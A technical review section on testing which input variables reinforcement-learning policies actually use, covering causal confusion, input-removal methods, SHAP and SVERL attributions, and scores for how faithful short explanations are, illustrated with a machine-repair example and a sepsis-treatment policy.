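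A trained agent settles on one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. Once it is on either path, its location reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal. An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because its location doesn't reveal the colour.

Formally, let Φ(s) be the variables that the policy retains from state s. The policy π confounds this reduced description if, for some state and action a,

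R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches Φ(s) by following its policy. The "do" on the right means that someone sets those variables directly, whatever the values of the others. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual path always earns 1. An agent placed there might have seen either signal, so it might earn 1 or lose 1.

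To test whether trained agents forget, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice to the maze that slides the agent from one path to the other. They compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's episodes, with DQN, which also learns from a store of older ones. PPO's return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the policy's habit formed, although its return on the normal maze stayed high. DQN continued to do well on both mazes when it stored 100,000 experiences, but its performance on ice declined when it stored only the last 10,000.

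More varied experience helped. PPO still worked on ice when random actions replaced 20% of its choices during training, and DQN could work with the small store if it kept exploring. But random actions did not prevent the problem in a second task, Key2Door, in which the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

Suau and colleagues also switched the signal in the PPO agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had the most influence near the goals, but after 100,000 it mattered only at the start of the path. The shortest path takes eight moves, so the signal then determined only one action in eight, but that action determines which goal the agent reaches. An average over all steps would probably rank the signal far below location, so a short list could easily omit it.

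The policy may also use a variable that has nothing to do with the task. In an example called Watch the Time, the agent sees its location and a clock. It always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, so it is always in the same place at a given time and can choose every action by the clock alone. Someone who shortened the list using knowledge of the task would probably delete the clock first.

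*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up, traces part of the problem to the values used in training. In its version of Key2Door, an agent moving at random has the key 83% of the times it is next to the door. Moving towards the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so training on Q-values gives no weight to the rare failures. Subtracting the average value for that location gives the advantage, which is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so a rare failure gets more than twice the weight of a common success.

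PPO agents trained on advantages handled unfamiliar paths in all three test mazes, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. However, most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of training data, and in Key2Door this rescaling removed the benefit. Suau suspects that it also explains PPO's failures in the earlier study. The mazes were simple and designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks.

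### Causal confusion

Misleading correlations can also come from the task or its training data. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) use "causal confusion" to mean a policy's reliance on correlations that don't hold in every state. Their example is a medical system that has learned to associate arm pain with heart attacks and recommends urgent care for a minor arm injury. A doctor will find a list convincing if it gives "heart attack" as the reason for urgent care, even if the system is responding to the arm pain.

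Their method, also called ReCCoVER, looks for such reliance before anyone deploys the policy:

1. Find the critical states, defined as those with a higher expected return than any state the agent can reach in one step. These often come just before a large reward.
2. Train one network to act with different subsets of the input variables, which gives a separate policy for each subset.
3. In each critical state, force one variable to a new value. Keep the altered state if it is rare in the policy's experience.
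4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from there for a few steps. Flag the state if the original does much worse than one of the others.

The subset policies show whether an altered task is still solvable. If every policy fails, the change may simply have made the goal unreachable.

Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on a taxi task with an extra variable, a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination. They trained a policy to use the description and ignore the destination. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible drop-off point. It flagged no pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet. After they retrained the policy to use the destination once the passenger was aboard, ReCCoVER flagged no states.

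In a traffic task, the confused policy copied the car in front and ignored the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged the state in which the car in front drives through a red light. A policy that ignored that car's movements stopped correctly there but would risk a collision elsewhere, so no single short list would be right for both situations.

These tests show that ReCCoVER can find a planted fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one. People had to inspect the flagged cases by hand, and the researchers tried only four of the 32 possible subsets in the taxi task. A flag is indirect evidence, since the original policy may do badly in an altered state because it never trained there. ReCCoVER also reports only reliance that lowers the return, so it doesn't flag harmless use of an unlisted variable.

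Later studies have found similar shortcuts in other systems. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion was more common with one background colour. Against a white background, the policy often chose the horizontal pull and made the upper book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%.

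In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of shortcut in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents trained on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. In one experiment, every factual question carried a tag resembling a web-index reference. When the researchers put this tag on school-level mathematics problems, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

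Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. A classifier that predicted whether the answer was right would therefore give the tag almost no importance, even though the tag strongly affected the agent's actions. Tags associated with code had little effect, apparently because the agents made little progress on the mathematics problems during training. Penalising tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect of the search tags.

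Designers can prevent some shortcuts by withholding misleading inputs. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that receives four core variables and none of the eight that merely correlate with reward. But this requires the designer to know which variables are misleading.

### When an omission is harmless

There is still a good case for short lists, because nobody can use fifty variables to understand one decision, and many of the fifty may be redundant. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with 10,822 possible inputs, each a Facebook page that a user may have liked. A simulated advertiser targeted one user who had liked 64 of them. Removing any one of five of those 64 pages would have reversed the decision, so naming a single page was enough to explain it. SHAP was less reliable. In five runs with its usual sampling method, only one page made the top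 three every time.

Leaving a variable off the list does not hurt predictions of the policy's actions if the listed variables determine the action in every state where someone will use the explanation. In symbols, π(s) = π(s′) whenever two such states s and s′ have the same values for the listed variables. Under this condition, the machine's list can omit temperature and load, but not the stock of spare parts. It can also name only one of four vibration sensors, as long as all four readings agree.

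The range of states therefore matters as much as the list. Suau and colleagues distinguish sets of variables that suffice to predict rewards and next states everywhere from sets that suffice only in the states a particular policy visits. A variable that is redundant on the usual path may be needed elsewhere. In the Frozen T-Maze, "location" correctly explains the trained agent's moves after the first one, even on the ice. A list that included the signal at those later steps would look more sensible, but it would hide why the agent goes to the wrong goal.

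An operator who wants to know what a policy will do in ordinary states can safely use a short list that meets this condition on those states. An accident investigator needs stronger evidence, because accidents often involve a failed sensor or a blocked route, and variables that are normally correlated may no longer be correlated in those cases.

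## Testing which variables the policy uses

The most direct way to find out whether a policy uses a variable is to remove it from the input. This works for any variable, whether or not it appears in the explanation's short list, and doesn't require a classifier trained to imitate the policy. But a trained network can't run with an input missing, so the engineer has to substitute another value, and the choice of value can change the result.

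### Ways to withhold a variable

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, all work by withholding inputs. The methods differ in how they replace the withheld inputs, which output they examine and how they turn the results into scores. Replacing the inputs causes most of the problems when testing a policy.

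The simplest approach is to give the variable the same value in every state, often zero or its average. This assumes that the value is neutral, and for many variables no neutral value exists. In the machine, vibration reaches the policy through the fault classifier, so the engineer has to change V at the classifier's input and run both models. With V fixed at 0, every machine counts as still and the policy runs all of them. With V fixed at its average of 0.5, the fault probability becomes

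f = 0.33 + 0.30T + 0.04L

which is above the threshold of 0.5 whenever the machine is hot. Temperature never affects a decision in a real state, but now it alone determines whether the machine runs. Both substitutions change 8 of the 16 actions, so an engineer who only counted changes would not notice the difference.

Cutting the input's connections sounds more thorough, but for an ordinary network it is the same as setting the input to zero. Unit j in the first layer computes

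Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

where xᵢ is input i, wⱼᵢ the weight on it and bⱼ a constant. Setting wⱼᵢ to zero for every j removes the term for input i, exactly as xᵢ = 0 would. If the designers have rescaled each input to average zero, this amounts to fixing the variable at its average. Otherwise zero may carry a definite meaning. For P it means an empty shelf, so cutting P turns all four repairs into slowdowns. Fixing P at 1 has the opposite effect, and the policy orders repairs with parts that don't exist.

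Shuffling a variable's values across states, or redrawing them at random from its usual range, avoids choosing a single value but assumes that the policy's response to the new combinations is meaningful. In the machine example, redrawing V changes the action in 50% of states on average, because half of the draws change V and every change in V changes the action. Redrawing P changes the action in 25% of states, since stock matters only when the machine vibrates. Redrawing T or L never changes the action.

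The engineer can also draw only values that fit the remaining variables, much like the restricted shuffling used on classifiers. The machine's variables are independent, so this gives the same percentages as ordinary shuffling. In real data, hardly any two patients match on 46 continuous measurements, so the engineer needs another model to generate plausible values for the 47th. Errors in that model affect the test.

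Retraining without the variable needs no substitute value but, as with a classifier, produces a different model. On average, a hot machine has a fault probability of at least 0.63 when its vibration is unknown. A policy trained without V might therefore learn to stop machines because they are hot, which the original never does. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because each variable requires a new training run.

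Retraining is the only way to test variables that the designers excluded before training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, started with 29 candidate variables for a policy that sets steroid doses. They kept the 17 that a regression selected as predictors of death in hospital, trained the policy on those, and explained it with SHAP. No test on the finished policy can show whether any of the other 12 would have improved the dosing. They also mention earlier steroid exposure when discussing the SHAP results, but it isn't among the 17 inputs they list, so it is unclear how SHAP could have assigned it an attribution.

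### States that never occur

The main objection to changing a policy's inputs, as with permutation importance, is that the altered states may be impossible, and training doesn't constrain the policy's response to them. If shuffling pairs one patient's blood pressure with another's heart rate, a changed action might reflect real dependence on heart rate, or it might be an arbitrary response to an impossible combination. *ReShap* gives this as its reason for avoiding simple masking when it computes the policy's Shapley values.

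Drawing values that fit the remaining variables is the usual reply. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only way of removing an input that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But this realism makes the test less sensitive to what the policy computes. Take the two identical vibration sensors again, with a classifier that uses only the first. The engineer withholds that one:

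| Method | What replaces the first sensor's reading | Actions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Fix at zero, or cut the connections | "Still" in every state | 50% |
| Shuffle or redraw | A random reading | 50% |
| Draw a value that fits the rest | The second sensor's reading | 0% |
| Retrain | Nothing, but the new policy can use the second sensor | 0% if it learns the same rule |

The zero in the third row means that the sensor adds no information beyond what the other variables supply, which can be true even if the policy uses the sensor.

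Defenders of independent redrawing accept the impossible states it creates because it gives an unused variable a score of exactly zero. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that this guarantee matters little for neural networks, which tend to use every input to some degree. They also argue that a policy's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted. The first argument is only partly convincing, because an input the network barely uses will usually get a small score from independent redrawing but can get a large one from drawing realistic values.

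Another reply is that some strange states are worth testing for their own sake. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* tested a compressed-air controller on hand-made inputs that were absent from its training data, such as different pressures combined with rising demand forecasts, to see whether its responses were physically sensible and where it switched compressors on. An engineer worried about a broken sensor needs the same kind of test.

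The objection is strongest when someone uses an impossible state to explain an ordinary decision. For ordinary decisions, realistic values are better for testing what information the policy needs. Independent redrawing is better for testing which input variables the policy directly depends on, preferably with a check on how far the altered states are from real ones.

### A sepsis policy that follows the last dose

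In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied input removal to a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COOL-MC connects trained policies to a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a system whose transition probabilities are all known. This avoids the sampling noise that comes with trial episodes.

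The patients come from ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from about 17,000 hospital records. The benchmark groups patients' conditions into 716 clusters. The policy receives 47 inputs that describe the centre of the patient's current cluster, and picks one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies.

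Model checking showed that the probability of survival in this benchmark ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best. Gross first trained a network to copy the best policy, then continued with reinforcement learning while a safety layer replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished policy reached the maximum survival probability of 0.8751, so its return alone showed no weakness.

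Gross then tested the inputs one at a time:

1. Set to zero all the weights that lead from one input into the network.
2. Run the altered policy through the states it can reach, and record the action it picks in each.
3. Use the model checker to compute the survival probability that results from these actions.
4. Restore the weights and repeat with the next input.

The most influential input was the total fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing it lowered survival more than removing any other input. As a second test, Gross shuffled each input's values across states and measured how much the choice of action changed. The previous fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of states, and every simulated patient passed through at least one of those states.

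Gross concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This doesn't hurt its performance on the benchmark, where past doses are correlated with the patient's condition, but the same rule could fail in a hospital where doctors dosed differently.

Two tests give good evidence that the policy depends on the previous dose. They replace the removed input in different ways but agree, and both use the policy itself instead of a classifier. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the policy "relies almost entirely" on past dosing, because an input can rank first in nearly every state while the other 46 together matter more. Gross could have tested this claim by removing all 46 at once and checking whether the policy still chose the same treatments.

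The result could also arise because the network uses the previous dose to identify the cluster. Each cluster has fixed values for its 47 inputs, so if nearly every cluster has a different previous dose, the network could use that number to look up the treatment it learned for the cluster. The policy would then depend heavily on the dose without following any dosing habit. Both explanations raise the same concern about new patients, but they would require different fixes.

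The objection about impossible states applies here too. The policy was trained on at most a few hundred distinct combinations of inputs, so setting one input to zero usually creates a combination absent from the training data. This may explain part of the fall in survival. Depending on how the input was scaled, zero could also mean either no fluid or an average dose.

Survival is also an insensitive measure of whether the policy uses an input. In some states several treatments are equally good, so swapping one for another doesn't change survival. An input may therefore affect which treatment a patient gets without affecting survival.

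The survival figures are exact for the benchmark but not for patients. Clustering discards clinical detail, the records date from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC handles only policies that choose from a fixed set of actions and have no memory of earlier states, though that history can be added to the inputs. It cannot handle very large state spaces.

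### SHAP rankings and lost return

Gross's two tests agreed about the top input, but a ranking and a removal test can disagree. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) compared the two in six simulated tasks, one landing a spacecraft and five moving different kinds of robot. They computed SHAP values for each trained policy's actions and ranked the inputs by mean absolute value, after adjusting for how much each part of the action normally varies. They then fixed one input at a time at its average and measured the return over 100 episodes.

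If SHAP identifies the inputs that matter for performance, removing a high-ranked input should leave a low return, which gives a correlation near −1.

| Task | Inputs | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |

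The correlation is strong in the two tasks with the fewest inputs and moderate in three others. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, it disappears because removing any input ruins performance. Across the tasks, the worst mismatches were low-ranked inputs whose removal made the robot fall over or ended the episode early. A small error in the action can cause this, but SHAP measures how much the action changes, not the consequences.

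Engelhardt and colleagues also trained new Hopper policies, each with one input set to zero throughout. Most earned around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original, although the policies missing one of three particular inputs did worse. The original policy therefore depended on every input, including some that the task doesn't require. Fixing an angle at its average while the robot keeps moving may also produce physically impossible postures, which could explain some of the original policy's collapse.

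Inputs that had little effect when hidden one at a time often caused a complete breakdown when the researchers hid them together. This is their most important observation for short lists. A list of five variables from 17 implies that the policy can manage without the other 12 together, which can't be established by removing them one at a time.

Computational noise probably does not explain the mismatches. SHAP values changed little once the background data contained at least five representative states, and choosing those states by clustering gave smaller errors than choosing them at random. The rankings were stable, but they measured influence on actions, while the removal test measured return.

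### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek's framework, SVERL, makes this distinction by defining separate Shapley values for three quantities: the probability that the policy picks an action (behaviour), the return from its choices (outcome), and someone's estimate of that return (prediction). A common mistake is to compute attributions for one and present them as explanations of another.

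Let C be the set of variables whose values are known in state s, and let S be a state drawn from those the policy visits. The three quantities are:

- **Behaviour:** E[π(S, a) | S matches s on C], the average probability of action a over visited states that match the known values.
- **Outcome:** the expected return from s if the agent acts on these averaged probabilities whenever it is in s, and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
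- **Prediction:** E[v̂(S) | S matches s on C], where v̂ is the estimate of the return.

Each quantity then replaces v in the general Shapley formula. The averaging is one way to draw realistic values. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek prove that the averaged rule is closer to the original policy, in mean squared error, than any other rule that uses only C.

In the main example, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance receive equal credit throughout, and the table gives each one's value.

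| Junction | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect the return, because both routes to the goal are equally long. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the vehicle off the map. Guessing there would earn 4 on average instead of 9, and the two variables share the difference of 5. The prediction values are negative at the first junction because its sign marks a place where the return is below the average of 8.5.

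The example also shows a drawback of realistic averaging. The vehicle follows only the arrow, but distance gets half the credit for its behaviour because either reading identifies the junction it has reached. Redrawing the inputs independently would give direction 0.5 and distance zero.

The contrast is sharper in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, where the player can always draw but never win. In one position the player must block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks in that line get the most credit for the outcome, but every square gets zero credit for the prediction, because the expected result is a draw in every position. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to a policy's estimate of return, which would explain nothing about the block. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also computes its attributions from a value estimate,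 with a choice between independent and realistic redrawing. Both kinds of attribution are prediction values in SVERL's terms, and a reader shouldn't take them as reasons for an action.

The machine's behaviour values are easy to work out by hand. Take a vibrating machine with a part in stock, which the policy repairs. The probability of a repair depends on what is known:

| Known variables | Probability of repair |
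|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| V = 1 | 0.5 |
| P = 1 | 0.5 |
| V = 1 and P = 1 | 1 |

Learning V first raises the probability of repair by 0.25, and learning V after P raises it by 0.5. V's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.375, and P's is the same. T and L get zero because learning them never changes the probability. The values add up to 0.75, the difference between the probability of repair in this case, 1, and the average probability, 0.25.

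The values differ for other actions. For the decision to run a still machine, V's value is 0.5 and P's is zero, since stock is irrelevant to that decision. The next table compares these results with the fault classifier's ranking.

| Variable | Classifier's SHAP share | Actions changed by redrawing | "Repair", V = P = 1 | "Run", V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 64% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| T | 32% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
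| L | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| P | not ranked | 25% | 0.375 | 0 |

Both policy-side tests lead to the correct list, "vibration and stock". However, with the two identical sensors, realistic averaging again credits the unused one, giving 0.167 to each sensor and 0.417 to stock.

Averaging the signed behaviour values over the states the policy visits can't rank the variables for the whole policy. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek prove that this average is zero for every variable, because each state's values measure deviations from the policy's own average. For "repair", V has values of 0.375, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.125 in the four combinations of V and P, which sum to zero. Averaging their absolute values gives 0.25 but loses the direction of the effect.

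### Approximating the values with FastSVERL

Exact SVERL values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of variables grows, because each combination of known variables needs its own average over the policy's states. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek computed exact Shapley values for a Minesweeper game with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, which they describe as near the feasible limit.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact sums with trained networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour as follows:

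1. Take a state that the policy has visited and hide a random set of its variables behind a value that never occurs in real data.
2. Train a network to predict the policy's original action probabilities from what remains. Many states look identical once some variables are hidden, so the network learns the average over them, which is the quantity SVERL requires.
3. Train a second network to output a Shapley value for every input, so that the values for any known set add up as closely as possible to the change in the first network's output.
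4. Spread any remaining difference equally over the inputs, so that the total is right.

The placeholder in the first step doesn't cause the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs, because only the explaining network receives it, never the policy, and the explaining network has been trained to handle it. Once trained, the second network produces all the values for a state in one pass. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return for each combination of explained state and known variables.

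Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks' accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each of the networks needed to explain outcomes. For an action probability, that would mean a typical error of up to 0.1, so small differences between two variables could still be unreliable. Errors also carried over from one network to the next.

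They then trained behaviour explanations for larger versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest with at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. It is impressive how little extra computing the larger games needed, but this isn't evidence of accuracy, because nobody can calculate the true values at that size. The second network's low error shows only that it reproduces the first network's estimates.

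One explanation from the largest game looks plausible. The player has to guess a four-letter code, and the second, third and fourth guesses supply enough information for the next move. Those guesses and their clues get most of the credit, while the empty rows get almost none. However, inaccurate numbers could also produce a plausible pattern.

A simpler variant drops the first network and, whenever training needs an average, uses the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the known values. Single draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the small game, this variant halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of exact averages.

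FastSVERL can also update its explanations while the policy is still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the policy improved quickly, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low. Data from earlier versions of the policy are less useful. Reweighting them reduced the error, but fresh data still gave more accurate explanations.

The games have discrete states, so matching states are easy to define. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous measurements as a key difficulty, because recorded experience covers continuous state spaces only thinly. A hospital policy with dozens of continuous inputs would be a much harder test, since most of the averages would depend on the network's estimates for patients absent from its training data.

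## Scoring the faithfulness of a short explanation

Even exact Shapley values for a policy would not show whether two variables out of four, or five out of 47, are enough to explain its decisions. To test this, researchers have proposed many ways to score the selected variables as a group, but several of these scores can be high even when the selection omits something important.

### Keeping the list and removing it

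Let s⁺ be a state in which the listed variables keep their values and all the others are redrawn at random. Let s⁻ be the same state with only the listed variables redrawn. Over the states the policy visits,

sufficiency = share of draws in which π(s⁺) = π(s)

comprehensiveness = share of draws in which π(s⁻) ≠ π(s)

High sufficiency means the listed variables usually determine the action. High comprehensiveness means the action usually changes when the listed variables do. The table gives both scores for every pair of variables in the machine example.

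| Listed pair | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| V and P | 100% | 62.5% |
| V and T | 75% | 50% |
| V and L | 75% | 50% |
| T and P | 50% | 25% |
| L and P | 50% | 25% |
| T and L | 37.5% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 35% |

The classifier's list, "V and T", scores 75% for sufficiency, only 10 percentage points above the average for a pair picked at random. Even T and L score 37.5%, although neither ever affects a decision, because a random action is sometimes the right one.

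Comprehensiveness has the opposite problem. Redrawing V and T changes the action in 50% of cases, which is four-fifths of the maximum, because redrawing all four variables changes it in only 62.5%. The score also doesn't show that P is missing from the explanation, since P keeps its value throughout the test.

Neither score penalises unnecessary variables. "V, P and T" scores the same as "V and P", and a list of all four variables has perfect sufficiency. Scores are therefore comparable only between lists of the same length.

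A list can also do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a policy stops a machine if either of two sensors reads 1, and both do. A list with only the first sensor is sufficient, but changing that sensor to 0 leaves the machine stopped, so comprehensiveness is zero. If the policy stops the machine only when both sensors read 1, the same list is comprehensive but not sufficient.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this is a general problem. They compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which for attributions φ and a random change I to the input x is

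infidelity = E[(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

This is the squared error from using the attributions to predict how the output will change. Any two of the three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not remove the conflict, because a list of variables can mean either "the decision depends on these" or "these are enough for the decision". Someone has to choose between these readings before choosing a score.

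Knowing how the explanation will be used can help with that choice. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant has to give the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule forbids leaving any of them out. A score that often fails to detect omissions, such as comprehensiveness, would be a poor way to audit such a notice.

### Curves, probabilities and returns

Deletion and insertion curves score a whole ranking. A deletion curve shows what happens as the researcher removes the top-ranked variable, then the top two, and so on. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the variables in the same order. With n variables and a the original action,

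deletion = (1/n) Σ p(a | top k removed)

insertion = (1/n) Σ p(a | only top k kept)

where k runs from 1 to n. This average height approximates the area under the curve. A good ranking has low deletion and high insertion. For the machine, with P placed last in the classifier's ranking because the classifier never receives it, the scores are:

| Order of variables | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
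| V, P, T, L | 41% | 94% |
| V, T, L, P (the classifier's ranking) | 47% | 81% |
| Average over all orders | 58% | 74% |

The classifier's ranking beats a random one on both scores because it puts V first. The area averages over lists of all lengths, but for a two-variable list the reader needs only the height of the insertion curve at k = 2, which is 75% for the classifier's ranking and 100% for the better one.

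These scores can use either the action itself or its probability. Many policies output a probability for each action, and the drop

π(a | s) − E[π(a | s⁻)]

picks up changes too small to alter the choice. If removing a variable lowers the probability of the chosen action from 0.95 to 0.55, action agreement is still perfect, but the policy has become much less decided. The reverse also happens, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can switch the action. A large drop shows that the policy's output is sensitive to the listed variables, but the size of the drop doesn't reveal whether the action would change.

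Loss of return is the drop in the agent's average return J when the listed variables are withheld:

loss of return = J(π) − J(π without the listed variables)

Cheng and colleagues describe this test as a common way to measure fidelity in reinforcement learning, along with the opposite test, in which removing the unlisted variables should barely reduce performance. A large loss shows that the policy needs the listed variables to perform well, but not which decisions they affect. As with the simulated robots and the sepsis policy, one bad action can cause a large loss, and actions can change without any loss.

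*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) scores rankings for robot policies in this way, by running the robot again from the same starting state with blocks of its input replaced. The deletion score is the resulting loss of success, so here higher is better. The paper's own ranking scored 0.810 and a random ranking 0.278. A simpler ranking, based on leaving out one block at a time, scored 0.780, which is not clearly different from 0.810. The two differed more on the insertion test, in which the robot received only the top-ranked blocks. There the paper's ranking scored 0.104 and the simpler one 0.017. Both insertion scores are very low, so even the better ranking rarely identified a small set of inputs with which the robot could do the task.

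### Comparing rankings and predicting actions

A classifier's ranking can also be scored by its correlation with attributions for the policy itself. Spearman's rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a variable's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For the machine, redrawing one variable at a time ranks V first and P second, with T and L tied. Allowing for the tie, the correlation with the classifier's ranking is 0.32 with P in last place. If the engineer compares only the three variables that the classifier receives, it rises to 0.87. The omission that makes the list misleading also makes its score look excellent.

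High correlations may be rare even without such omissions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP importance with the measured effect of changing each of 116 features inside a language model. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test. Language-model features differ greatly from a controller's inputs, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason to measure the correlation instead of assuming it is high.

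*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations test whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods designed to add up, such as SHAP, pass automatically. The machine's SHAP values pass even though they leave out spare parts.

Another approach is to give the explanation to a reader and see whether it helps the reader predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define

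normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A normalised gain of 1 means that the explanation removed every prediction error, and a negative gain means that it made predictions worse. The test covered 18 language models that explained their own answers. Other language models served as readers and predicted each model's answers to similar questions, for example about a patient of a different age. Explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 0.11 to 0.37. An average gain can hide the roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, in which every reader who had the explanation predicted wrongly.

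In the machine example, someone who knows only how often each action occurs should always guess "run", which is right half the time. Someone who also knows V and T, and which actions usually occur with their values, can be right 75% of the time, a gain of 0.5. With V and P, the gain is 1. The gain is a good measure of whether an explanation is informative, and unlike a satisfaction rating, it is based on answers that can be right or wrong. But, like action agreement, it can't show which of two identical sensors the policy uses.

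### When the part is rarely missing

So far the spare part has been out of stock half the time, so P's absence from the list is easy to notice. Suppose instead that the part is in stock 95% of the time. Someone who knows V and T can then guess "run" for every still machine and "repair" for every vibrating one.

| Kind of state | Share of states | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Not vibrating | 50% | 100% |
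| Vibrating, part in stock | 47.5% | 100% |
| Vibrating, no part | 2.5% | 0% |
| All states | 100% | 97.5% |

The list now scores 97.5%, but it is wrong in every fault state without a part. Someone would most want an explanation in these states, because the policy is slowing a faulty machine instead of repairing it.

A random baseline doesn't solve this problem. A reader who guesses the usual action from a randomly chosen pair is right in 74% of states on average, so "V and T" looks very good by comparison. Scoring each action separately exposes the fault. Guesses from "V and T" are right for every "run" and every "repair" but for no "slow", so the average over the three actions is only 67%.

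A baseline is still needed alongside a breakdown, because the same raw score can mean different things in different systems. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested neural networks that plan vehicle routes. For each of two networks, changing the input that an attribution method ranked highest altered the decision in 47% of steps. With random weights in place of the trained ones, the decision changed in 27% of steps for one network and 14% for the other. The 47% is therefore much stronger evidence of faithfulness for the network with the 14% baseline.

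A score for a short list needs to be compared with the average score for random lists of the same length, and broken down by kind of state or by action. Neither takes much extra work once the researcher has the removal code running.

### Matching actions or matching rewards

Under most of these scores, an explanation is good if it accounts for the policy's actions. Some researchers think it should account for the policy's rewards instead.

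In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chen, Wang and colleagues gave an early formal version of the action-based view. They wanted to turn attributions into a definite prediction so that nobody would have to interpret a heatmap. For each object in a game, such as a piece of food, they found the action to which it contributed most. They then took a vote among the objects near the player to predict the next move. The agreement score was the share of frames in which the predicted action matched the network's.

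In a simple Pac-Man with four moves, the best version used occlusion, which blanks out one input at a time, and agreed with the network in 68% of frames. Gradient-based attributions reached at most 30%, when uniform guessing would give 25%. In three games played from screen images, the best scores were only 38% to 46%. The ranking of methods also depended on how the votes were counted, so the agreement score reflects both the attributions and the voting rule. In Space Invaders, one gradient method came first of five when nearer objects had more weight and fourth when all objects within a set distance counted equally.

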